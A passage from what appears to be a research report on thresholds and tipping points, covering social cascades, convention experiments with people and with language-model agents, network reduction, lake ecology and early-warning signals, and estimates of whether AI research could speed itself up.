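| 5 | 1.33 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.91 | No |
| 8 | 0.34 | No |

Large cascades occur here only when the average number of contacts, ⟨k⟩, is between two critical values, about 1.02 and 5.8. Below this range, the network is too fragmented for a cascade to spread far, and above it, one adopter makes up too small a share of anyone's contacts to persuade them. Diseases, by contrast, spread more easily as contacts increase. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), diseases spread widely when their transmission rate is above about 1/⟨k⟩, while cascades need a threshold below about 1/⟨k⟩.

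Groups of friends who all know each other tend to slow a disease, because an infected person's contacts have often been exposed already. But these groups can help a cascade spread, because several friends can persuade the same person. The 2014 review reports that rewiring a network to remove such groups makes the average cascade smaller.

For infinite random networks with few short loops, *On Watts' Cascade Model with Random Link Weights* (2012) proves a general version of the condition. One randomly chosen adopter has a nonzero chance of starting a cascade that reaches a lasting share of the network only above the critical value. In simulations of finite networks, however, *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found large cascades well inside the region where the theory predicts none, because adoption can spread from one vulnerable cluster to another.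 This might happen through someone who needs two adopting contacts and has one in each cluster.

Watts's condition is sharp in theory, and applying it requires only two numbers if the network is random and everyone has the same threshold. If thresholds vary, applying it requires knowing how many people with each number of contacts are vulnerable, which is still far less information than a full map of who knows whom.

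### Three kinds of contagion

Dodds and Watts (2004), in *Universal behavior in a generalized model of contagion*, found a simplification that covers both diseases and social influence. In their model, each person meets one randomly chosen person at every step. If that person is infected, the first person receives a dose with probability p. People remember the doses from their last T encounters and become infected when the total reaches their threshold. Doses can vary in size, and thresholds can vary between people.

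Most of this detail does not affect the overall pattern, which for a given T depends only on P₁, the chance that one dose infects someone, and P₂, the chance that two doses do. The table gives invented values for a population that remembers ten encounters.

| P₁ | P₂ | Class | What a contagion needs to take hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | Epidemic threshold | p above 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | Vanishing critical mass | p above 0.5, or a large enough start at a somewhat lower p |
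| 0.05 | 0.6 | Pure critical mass | A large enough start, whatever the value of p |

Each infected person initially causes about T·p·P₁ new infections, so a very small outbreak grows if p is above 1/(T·P₁). If P₁ is less than 1/T, p would have to be above 1, which is impossible, so a few adopters can never start a lasting contagion.

Whether the change is gradual or abrupt depends on whether P₂ is greater than 2P₁. If it is, meaning two doses are more than twice as effective as one, the contagion spreads more easily as it becomes more common and can jump to a high level. Two independent exposures are always slightly less than twice as effective as one, so they give an ordinary epidemic threshold. In one of Dodds and Watts's examples, with p at 0.445, a contagion that starts with 17.4% of the population dies out, while one that starts with 17.5% eventually infects 90%.

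This is good evidence that many details about individuals can be ignored, much as they can near a phase transition. As with magnets, a population's class determines the form of the transition but not its exact location. Two populations with the same P₁ and P₂ have the same critical p for a very small outbreak, but in the abrupt cases the starting size they need can also depend on the effects of three or more doses.

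The exact solution assumes that people can recover immediately and become susceptible again. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) specifies that the three classes apply when people mix at random and the contagion starts vanishingly small, so they don't cover a network of friends or a large organised campaign. Further jumps can appear if the population contains very different groups, as Dodds and Watts show for a population in which 15% need one dose and 85% need six.

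They also warn that researchers can say little about how a contagion will behave without measuring P₁ and P₂. Both are hard to measure for a rumour or a political movement, but researchers at least know which two quantities to measure before the contagion starts.

### Eight versions of one music market

Historical records are poor tests of these models because each event happens only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) avoided this problem by running the same market several times. Its 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 unfamiliar songs.

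Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight separate "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero. In the first of two runs of the experiment, the songs were arranged randomly. In the second, participants who could see the counts also saw the songs ranked by popularity, which strengthened the influence of others.

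In both runs, popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's success also varied more between worlds than between groups of independent listeners. Both effects were larger in the second run. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any level of success was possible for the rest.

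Salganik and colleagues argue that knowing more about the songs or the participants couldn't remove this unpredictability, because the worlds had the same songs and statistically indistinguishable participants. Someone who knew every individual's taste and arrival time might have predicted the outcome better, but a small summary would leave out those details.

The experiment didn't vary a control parameter to look for a critical value, so it doesn't show whether a threshold exists. But its results count against the requirement that a few variables measured at the start should determine the outcome. Information about a song's quality is partly redundant across the eight worlds, since each world's rankings reveal some of it, but a song's final popularity in one world doesn't predict its popularity in another well. The link to redundancy is this report's inference from the results, not the researchers'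 claim.

### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues tested directly for a critical value. They placed 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, they paired people at random, showed both the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Pairs earned money if they typed the same name and lost money if they typed different ones. Participants saw only their own partner's choice, but every group soon agreed on one name.

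The researchers then added a committed minority of people who worked for them and always used the same new name. Each of five trials compared a group whose minority was below 25% with one whose minority was 25% or more. When the minority was smaller than 25%, an average of only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. When it was between 25% and 27%, between 72% and 100% were. The largest minority that failed was 21%. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had only one more person than the one that failed.

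A simplified version of the researchers' model shows where a number near 25% could come from. Suppose people remember the names their last few partners used and choose the more common one, picking at random if there is a tie. Let C be the committed share of the group and x the total share using the new name. The group is at rest when

x = C + (1 − C) · B(x)

where B(x) is the probability that someone who meets people at random would choose the new name. With a memory of 12 rounds and a minority of 21%, the group can rest at an x of about 23%, where only about 2% of the uncommitted people use the new name. Above a minority of about 24%, this state no longer exists, and the new name spreads to everyone. The critical minority depends on how far back people remember:

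| Rounds remembered | Critical minority |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 39% |

Centola and colleagues' own model gave a tipping point of 24.3% for large groups whose members remember their last 12 interactions. They chose that memory length because it matched participants' behaviour, and the model correctly predicted 80% of individual choices.

Of the experiments with people, this one comes closest to finding a clean threshold, because the change was sharp and the model used very few variables. The evidence that the threshold generalizes is weaker. The researchers don't expect 25% to be universal, and earlier proposals ranged from 10% to 40%. They also estimated memory length from the same ten groups whose tipping points they wanted to explain, though they used individual choices, which made this less circular than relying only on the final outcomes. A stronger test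 would measure memory in one set of people and use it to predict the size of the critical minority in another.

The task was also unusually simple. Participants had little reason to care what a face in a picture was called, they all had the same reason to agree, and any of them could meet any other. People may resist changes to customs they value. When the researchers added a bias towards the established name to their model, changing the name required only a slightly larger minority, but they didn't test this with participants.

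### Populations of language-model agents

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with AI agents. In the standard set-up, 24 copies of one language model played in random pairs. Each agent chose a letter, gaining 100 points if it matched its partner's and losing 50 if it didn't. Its instructions included a record of its last five rounds but didn't mention that it belonged to a larger group.

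Populations of each of the four models tested came to agree on one letter. Three did so within about 15 rounds per agent, and the older Llama 2 took longer. With one model, groups of 200 agreed about as quickly as small groups.

Groups of agents also developed preferences that individual agents hadn't shown. When the only options were Q and M, agents with no memory chose each about half the time. Yet all 40 populations of Llama 3 and all 40 of Llama 3.1 settled on M, as did 36 of 40 populations of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

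The preference came from how agents responded to their experience. A Llama 3.1 agent that had played M against Q, then Q against M, chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated as agents met others who had already shifted towards M. Testing single agents without a history would therefore have missed the variable that decided the outcome. With two letters and five remembered rounds, there are 1,024 possible full histories, and an agent could respond differently to each.

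The researchers next started with populations that already agreed on one letter and added agents committed to the other. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to overturn the agreement, and what share of the population they made up.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
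| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents. At the other extreme, Llama 2 populations abandoned M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the group.

The simple memory rule predicts a tipping point of 17% for agents that remember five rounds and 11% for the Llama 3 agents, which remembered three in this test, regardless of which letter is established. These predictions are close for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for Llama 3 when M is the established letter, but not for the other cases. Memory length alone is therefore not enough to predict the tipping point, even in a game where the researchers controlled almost everything.

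These populations have tipping points. When the minority reached a critical size, the whole population changed its convention, while smaller minorities produced a mixed state. But the critical size differed between models, and even between the two letters within the same model. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers ran each test only ten times, or three times for Llama 3. They also used a different population size and a slightly different procedure for Llama 3. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

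Critics objected that the models might have seen this kind of experiment in their training data. Ashery and colleagues had tried to reduce this risk by rewording the instructions and replacing the letters with random strings such as "XtmT2C", and populations still developed shared preferences. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers accepted that more work was needed. Random strings make it unlikely that agents had memorised the particular answers, but agents could still have learned from their training data how such games usually go, which would affect whether the conventions count as spontaneous. This wouldn't explain away the differences in critical size, so anyone trying to predict or prevent a tipping point would still have to measure the critical size for each model and convention.

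## Whether measured ecosystems and networks reduce to a few variables with thresholds

Models of riots, rumours and epidemics start from simple rules, so a few numbers can often describe them. For real ecosystems and networks, whether a few variables are enough to describe the system is a separate question from whether its behaviour changes sharply at a critical value, since either can be true without the other.

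### Replacing a network with one equation

In 2016, Jianxi Gao, Baruch Barzel and Albert-László Barabási proposed a way to replace a whole network with a single equation. Suppose the network has N parts, such as genes or species, and the activity of part i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = F(xᵢ) + Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ G(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here F is what part i would do alone, G is the effect of part j on it, and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between them. As *Compressing Complexity* (2026) explains, the method replaces the N activities with one average, x, that gives more weight to parts with more outgoing links. This average approximately follows

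dx/dt = F(x) + β · G(x, x)

The control parameter β is the same kind of average, taken over the parts' incoming links. If all links are equally strong and run both ways, β is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, where k is a part's number of links. In the SIS model, the equation then gives a threshold of 1/β, which is the mean-field threshold for a random network.

The same method can predict a sudden collapse. Suppose each gene's activity decays at a rate equal to x, and each linked gene adds x²/(1 + x²). The network is at rest when

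x = βx²/(1 + x²)

One solution is always x = 0, where every gene is inactive. The others satisfy x² − βx + 1 = 0, which has a real solution only if β is at least 2. At β = 2.5, the genes can stay active at x = 2. If links fail one after another, β falls and activity declines, reaching 1 at β = 2 and dropping to zero once β is below 2.

According to *Network resilience* (2020), these patterns depend only on the system's dynamics, not on how the network is connected. If the reduction were accurate, this would give a clean threshold, because two gene networks with different wiring would collapse at the same β, and anyone with a map of the links could calculate β in advance.

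### Where one equation is not enough

The reduction treats each part's neighbours as typical of the whole network. *Accuracy of a one-dimensional reduction of dynamical systems on networks* (2021) points out that many ecosystems break this assumption because they have two kinds of species, such as plants and pollinators, and each kind links only to the other. Two equations, one for each kind, are more accurate for these ecosystems.

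A star network with one hub and 100 leaves is an extreme example. Its β is 50.5, so the single equation predicts that an infection will persist if the ratio of infection rate to recovery rate is above 0.02. The eigenvalue threshold is 0.1, five times higher. One equation for the hub and another for the leaves together give exactly 0.1.

Choosing a different β only partly solves the problem. *Collapse of Resilience Patterns in Generalized Lotka-Volterra Dynamics and Beyond* (2016) examines whether the single equation is valid for any β, not only the one from Gao's formula. For the star, setting β to 10 corrects the threshold. But at a ratio of 0.2, the single equation then predicts an average infection level of 50%, while the full mean-field equations give 42%.

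*Compressing Complexity* reports that the reduction works exceptionally well for dense networks, but *Dimension Reduction of Higher-Order Dynamical Networks* (2026) says that no general framework identifies when one equation remains accurate if parts interact in groups of three or more. *Resilience Beyond Pairwise Networks* (2026) uses one equation for systems with both pairwise and group interactions, but it needs a separate structural coefficient for each. The threshold then becomes a curve, because the critical amount of one kind of interaction depends on the amount of the other.

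These tests compare the reduced equation with the full set of equations, sometimes using maps of real networks. They show whether the reduction summarises the model well, but not whether the model describes a real ecosystem.

### How many dimensions real networks have

In *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems*, Thibeault, Allard and Desrosiers (2022) asked how many variables are needed to describe a network. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the network's table of links into layers. Each layer combines one pattern of parts that send influence with one pattern of parts that receive it, and its singular value, σ, measures its strength. The low-rank hypothesis is that these values fall quickly from one layer to the next, so a few layers reproduce most of the table.

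One measure of effective dimension is the stable rank:

(σ₁² + σ₂² + … ) / σ₁²

A network with singular values of 10, 5, 1 and 1 has four layers but a stable rank of only 1.27, because the first layer dominates. The star has two singular values of 10, so its stable rank is 2, which matches the two equations it needs.

Thibeault and colleagues calculated these values for 679 real networks, including brains, ecosystems and social networks. The values usually fell quickly, and the stable rank was generally below 10% of the number of parts. This is good evidence that real networks have much simpler patterns of connection than their size allows. But for the fruit fly brain map in their data, which has 21,733 neurons, a stable rank of 10% would still mean more than 2,000 variables. Thibeault and colleagues warn that the effective dimension is often a considerable share of the number of parts, and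 that assuming otherwise can oversimplify a system.

They also tested whether low rank makes a system's behaviour easier to predict. Their measure of error resembles the commuting condition for causal models: it is the gap between summarising after the detailed calculation and summarising before it. For a linear system reduced to n variables, this gap, relative to the size of the system's state, is at most

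σₙ₊₁ / √n

For the network with values of 10, 5, 1 and 1, this limit is 5 with one variable and about 0.7 with two.

Most real systems aren't linear, so Thibeault and colleagues also simulated four nonlinear ones. On a network of contacts between 327 high-school students, the reduced equations predicted when an epidemic would emerge, and adding variables made the predictions more accurate at higher infection rates. This system passes both tests, though the epidemic was simulated. In a model of 838 kinds of gut microbe, the reduction error shrank more slowly than the singular values, and the full system could settle into several stable states, depending on where it started. Some artificial neural networks could be reduced without error, but only by keeping as many variables as the network's rank.

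Reducing the number of variables can also make the equations more complicated. In the original epidemic model, people infect each other in pairs, but the reduced variables can interact three at a time. Each reduced variable also combines information from most of the network, so it may be impossible to estimate from one part. A low-rank summary therefore isn't necessarily a natural latent, although Thibeault and colleagues don't discuss this inference. They also leave out adaptation, which matters wherever people change their behaviour in response to events.

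### Models in which most parameters hardly matter

A system can also be simple in that the predictions of a model of it depend on only a few combinations of the model's parameters. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015) calls such models sloppy. Researchers find these combinations with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes in the parameters alter the predictions. Combinations that strongly affect the predictions are called stiff, and the rest are called sloppy.

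Diffusion shows how this happens. Suppose that each second, one particle has a 1/4 chance of moving one place left, a 1/4 chance of moving one place right, and otherwise stays put. A second particle has a 1/8 chance of moving one place in each direction and a 1/32 chance of moving two. After one second, the second particle has a 6% chance of being two places away, while the first can't be there. After 1,000 seconds, each particle's position has a standard deviation of about 22 places, and the two probability distributions are almost identical.

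If p₁ and p₂ are the total chances of moving one place and two places, the stiff combination is p₁ + 4p₂, which is 0.5 for both particles. It determines the diffusion constant, which describes how fast particles spread. In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) found that stiff combinations of this kind emerge as physical systems are observed over longer times and distances. They found a similar pattern in many-parameter models from other areas of science.

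This supports the idea that much of the detail stops mattering at a distance. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that it explains why people can understand a complex world. But the result depends on what someone wants to predict, since p₂ matters a great deal for the particle's position after one second. It also doesn't imply a threshold, because doubling p₁ + 4p₂ doubles the variance of the particle's position.

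A parameter that looks unimportant in one state can determine whether a transition to another occurs. In the gene example, activity near zero decays at almost the same rate whatever β is, so someone who observed only an inactive network would have little chance of estimating β, even though it determines whether the network could become active.

### Looking for thresholds in field data

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge* (Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues, 2020) tested whether thresholds appear in data from real ecosystems. It pooled 4,601 measurements from field experiments and observations in earlier meta-analyses. Each measurement compared an ecosystem under some pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or fishing, with one under less pressure. The outcomes were functions of whole communities, such as plant growth.

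They divided the data into 36 sets and ran three tests on each.

| Question | Sets that gave a positive result |
|---|---|
| Does the response change as pressure increases? | 23 |
| Does the spread of responses change with pressure? | 8 |
| Do the responses form two or more separate groups? | 0 |

A change in spread could mean that some ecosystems had crossed a threshold while others hadn't. But only three of the eight sets had the pattern a threshold would produce: those on the effects of land use on mammals, warming on corals and fertiliser on soil microbes. Most ecosystems responded more strongly as pressure increased, with a lot of variation and no visible jump. Even the weakest pressures sometimes had large effects.

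Other ecologists replied that pooling data can hide real thresholds. Suppose 100 lakes each jump from clear to murky, but their critical levels of pollution are spread evenly between 2 and 8. As pollution rises from 2 to 8, the average murkiness increases in a straight line, although no lake changes gradually. At a level of 5, half the lakes are clear and half are murky, so a test for two groups might still detect the jumps. But if random variation between lakes has a standard deviation of at least half the size of the jump, the two groups merge into a single peak.

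Simulations by Hillebrand and colleagues confirm that this is a serious limitation. Their tests worked well on ideal data, but the test for separate groups lost its power at moderate noise. They argue that managers can't use thresholds that nobody can detect, though they acknowledge that their results don't rule out tipping points.

The critics answered that a threshold can be useful even if its location is uncertain. In experiments with fishers, knowing that a threshold existed was enough to make participants avoid it. The critics also noted that officials can set pollution limits without assuming a threshold exists.

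This evidence counts against simple thresholds, whichever side is right about how common thresholds are. If each lake has its own critical level, a threshold measured in one lake can't be applied to another unless someone can explain why the two differ.

### Shallow lakes

Shallow lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two stable states. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how each state maintains itself. In a clear lake, plants hold the sediment in place and take up nutrients. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and fish stir up the sediment. The tiny animals that eat algae have no plants to hide in, so fish eat them.

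According to this theory, a lake with between 50 and 200 micrograms of phosphorus per litre could be in either state. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, looked for the two states in data from 902 lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They measured algae by the chlorophyll in the water, and used simulated lakes to check that their tests could detect two states when both were present.

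The real lakes matched the simulations without alternative states. Chlorophyll rose steadily with nutrients, and the lakes didn't form two groups. Phosphorus explained 44% of the variation in chlorophyll in data from a single year and 83% in five-year averages.

Those two figures come from different samples, because only 99 lakes had five years of data. In those 99 lakes, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in a single year, so averaging accounts for only the increase from 70% to 83%. The smaller sample also makes it harder to rule out alternative states in a minority of lakes. Still, on this evidence, shallow lakes pass only the first test, because one variable predicts most of the long-term difference between them without any threshold.

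Studies of individual lakes provide more support for thresholds. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, a 2026 review, describes sediment from a lake that flickered between clear and murky for years before becoming permanently murky, and an experiment in which researchers gradually increased the pressure from predatory fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed abruptly. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Davidson and colleagues, because some lakes may change abruptly, particularly when something other than nutrients changes, even if nutrients have a gradual effect across lakes as a whole.

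### Thresholds that depend on many variables

In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) call for moving beyond models with a single threshold. They define a tipping point by three properties: feedback that reinforces the change, a large response to a small additional push, and persistence after the push ends. They don't count smartphone adoption as a tipping point because it had reinforcing feedback but no sharp threshold.

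Their main example is the Amazon rainforest. Abrams and colleagues explain that the amount of deforestation that would start large-scale dieback, which people often put at 40%, also depends on temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire. The forest might survive 50% deforestation under some conditions and collapse at 20% under others. With two such variables, the threshold is a curve, and with three it is a surface.

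A surface can still reduce to a single threshold if someone finds the right combination of variables, like the sled's ratio of slope to friction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Amazon collapses when the percentage deforested plus ten times the warming in degrees exceeds 50. The critical amount of deforestation would be 40% after one degree of warming and 20% after three, but the threshold for the combined number would be 50 in both cases.

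Finding such a combination requires observations under many conditions, but there is only one Amazon to observe. Testing five levels of each of four variables would take 625 combinations, so researchers have to rely heavily on models. The same problem affects the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries warm water north. Abrams and colleagues list a threshold of about 4°C of warming for it, though they also criticise claims that it has a fixed critical value regardless of other conditions.

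This evidence is stronger for abrupt transitions than for clean thresholds. Abrams and colleagues synthesise earlier research and don't test how common tipping points are. They consider thresholds weakest in social systems, where people can anticipate a transition and act to prevent or hasten it.

### Early-warning signals

A system might show signs of approaching a critical value even if that value is unknown. Near many tipping points, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Suppose a random shock changes the amount of algae in a lake every week, and a fraction a of any disturbance remains a week later. The variance of the amount of algae is then 1/(1 − a²) times the variance of the shocks.

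| Share of a disturbance left after a week | Variance relative to the shocks |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.98 | 25 |

The correlation between one week and the next equals a, so it rises too. An observer could therefore watch for rising variance and correlation without knowing the critical value, the control parameter or the equations.

Abrams and colleagues note that these signals don't appear when a large random shock causes the transition, or when conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up. The signals can also appear without a transition. If the weather becomes more variable and the shocks double in size, the variance quadruples even though the lake recovers as quickly as before. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always give warning signals despite having no critical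 transitions.

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on plankton records from nine lakes. They first checked for critical transitions, in which the plankton shifted abruptly both over time and in response to the environment, and had two distinct states. Each lake had one series for plant plankton and one for animal plankton, and only four of the 18 series qualified. No lake had a critical transition in both kinds of plankton.

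Most of the signals predicted transitions no better than chance, even though O'Brien and colleagues had processed the data in the way that most favored the signals. Signals that combined several species did slightly better, while a machine-learning model did poorly. Short records are part of the problem. The lakes had a median of 17 years of usable data. With 17 yearly values, the estimated correlation between one year and the next has a standard error of about 0.2, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

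Other tests have had better results. *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse* (2016) combined several indicators, including changes in the animals' traits. When a rise of one standard deviation in the combined signal triggered a warning, the method could detect a collapse up to 16 days ahead, but its false-positive rate was over 50%. Requiring a rise of two standard deviations reduced that rate to about 10% while still detecting up to 65% of collapses.

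### How clear cases can mislead

Even a 10% false-positive rate can make warnings unreliable if collapses are rare. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 lakes are about to collapse, and a signal has the error rates of that stricter setting. It would warn about 13 of the 20 but also give false warnings for 98 of the other 980, so only 12% of its warnings would be right.

A researcher who studied only the 20 lakes that collapsed would miss this, because they would find a warning before 13 of the 20 collapses and might conclude that the signal worked well. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers have generally tested newer methods on simulations and "cherry-picked" examples of real transitions, and that most earlier work neglected systems that stayed stable.

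The same bias affects estimates of how common thresholds are, because abrupt collapses attract more attention than gradual declines. Davidson and colleagues cite a review of 135 reported regime shifts in fresh water, which found that very few met the criteria for a true regime shift. Whether a lake counts also depends on the definition used. Earlier researchers had reported a regime shift in Lake Mendota, but neither of its plankton series met O'Brien and colleagues' criteria for a critical transition. One series from neighbouring Lake Monona did meet them, though nobody had previously reported a regime shift there.

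## Thresholds proposed for AI progress and AI risk

AI researchers use the word "threshold" for the point at which AI research would start to speed itself up, the level of AI ability at which a company promises to act, and the model size at which a skill seems to appear suddenly. The comparisons below with the natural abstraction hypothesis and clean thresholds are this report's inferences, not claims from the sources.

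### When AI research would speed itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the work of improving AI software. Each improvement makes them more productive, so the next one could come sooner. But the easiest improvements come first, so the next one also takes more work.

Let A be algorithmic efficiency. When A doubles, developers need half as much computing power, or compute, to train an equally capable model. A standard economic model of research gives

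growth rate of A = k · R^λ / A^β

Here k is a constant, R is research effort, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If doubling A also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, then R is proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if λ > β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1. The table assumes that β is 0.5 and that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

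| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 78 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.6 | 9.7 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings would fit into a little over five years, so the equation has to fail at some point. Like the reproduction number, r has a critical value of 1 in every such system, but someone still has to measure r itself.

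Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether r is above 1 in practice. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 18 months if r stayed at those levels and nothing else limited progress. They say the uncertainty is substantial.

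Progress may accelerate only slowly after crossing the threshold. If r is 1.02, the pace of progress rises by only 7% while A doubles ten times, which is about a thousandfold improvement.

### How a fixed supply of compute changes the condition

AI researchers need chips both to think and to run experiments. Suppose effort is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers times the square root of the amount of experimentation. If the amount of experimentation is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 41%. The condition becomes λ/2 > β, so r has to be above 2. Progress would then slow in the last row of the table, and none of the estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 would be high enough.

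Better algorithms might also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments and the critical value could return to 1. But this wouldn't help much if researchers could learn what works only by testing on models nearly as large as the largest ones. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow. Nobody knows whether experiments do need this, though researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

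Compute can also limit what good algorithms achieve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large models, which would fit such a limit. However, developers may have found those algorithms because they expected more compute and had little reason to look for others.

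Tasks that only humans can do may also limit AI progress. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the result depends on the slower of two rates, so raising the faster one doesn't change it. The rates are how quickly effective compute grows and how quickly human-only tasks stop holding research back as their share shrinks.

Better AI brings in money that buys more chips, so the supply of compute isn't fixed. Cunningham and colleagues include such economic feedback loops in a matrix of how strongly each input increases the growth of the others. Progress accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is above 1, and the epidemic threshold for a network has the same form.

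An eigenvalue can describe only a small part of a network, and a threshold for AI progress could similarly describe only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities, so AI could get rapidly better at optimising code while improving slowly at messier work, and a single number for "AI capability" would hide this difference.

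The loop can also weaken as it runs. Suppose two stages of training each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no compute, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, in which the condition for acceleration holds for a while and then fails. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes the easy ones first.

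### Estimates of the feedback so far

Most AI research still involves people, so Cunningham and colleagues use a condition that doesn't assume full automation:

r · e · c > 1

Here c is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, when A grows by a factor of about 2.7. They estimate c at 6.5. The variable e is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. With these values, progress accelerates by itself only if each point adds at least 15% to research effort.

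To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. This works out to about 9% per point, but the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback is not currently strong enough, though it appears to be strengthening.

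This conclusion depends heavily on r. If r is 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the required gain falls from 15% to about 8%, so a 9% gain would be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running AI models to write code) grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the calculation assumes, r is lower and the required gain is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

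METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered this figure very uncertain.

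The estimate also depends on which models and benchmarks are included. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't easily check the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. One of Anthropic's founders, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing it might help other developers go faster.

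Even if the pace has doubled, the feedback may still be too weak to sustain acceleration. At 9% per point, the product r · e · c is about 0.56, so a 1% improvement in efficiency eventually leads to another 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. If people and compute keep growing at their usual rates, this feedback would eventually make progress more than twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, but the pace would then level off. Distinguishing this from self-sustaining acceleration would require evidence that the pace keeps rising even when the other inputs don't grow.

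TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reports that sceptics attribute the gains to spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but the redactions make the question hard to settle. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, point out that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda.

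### Capability levels as lines for decisions

AI companies also set capability thresholds in their safety policies. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold for AI research is reached when AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

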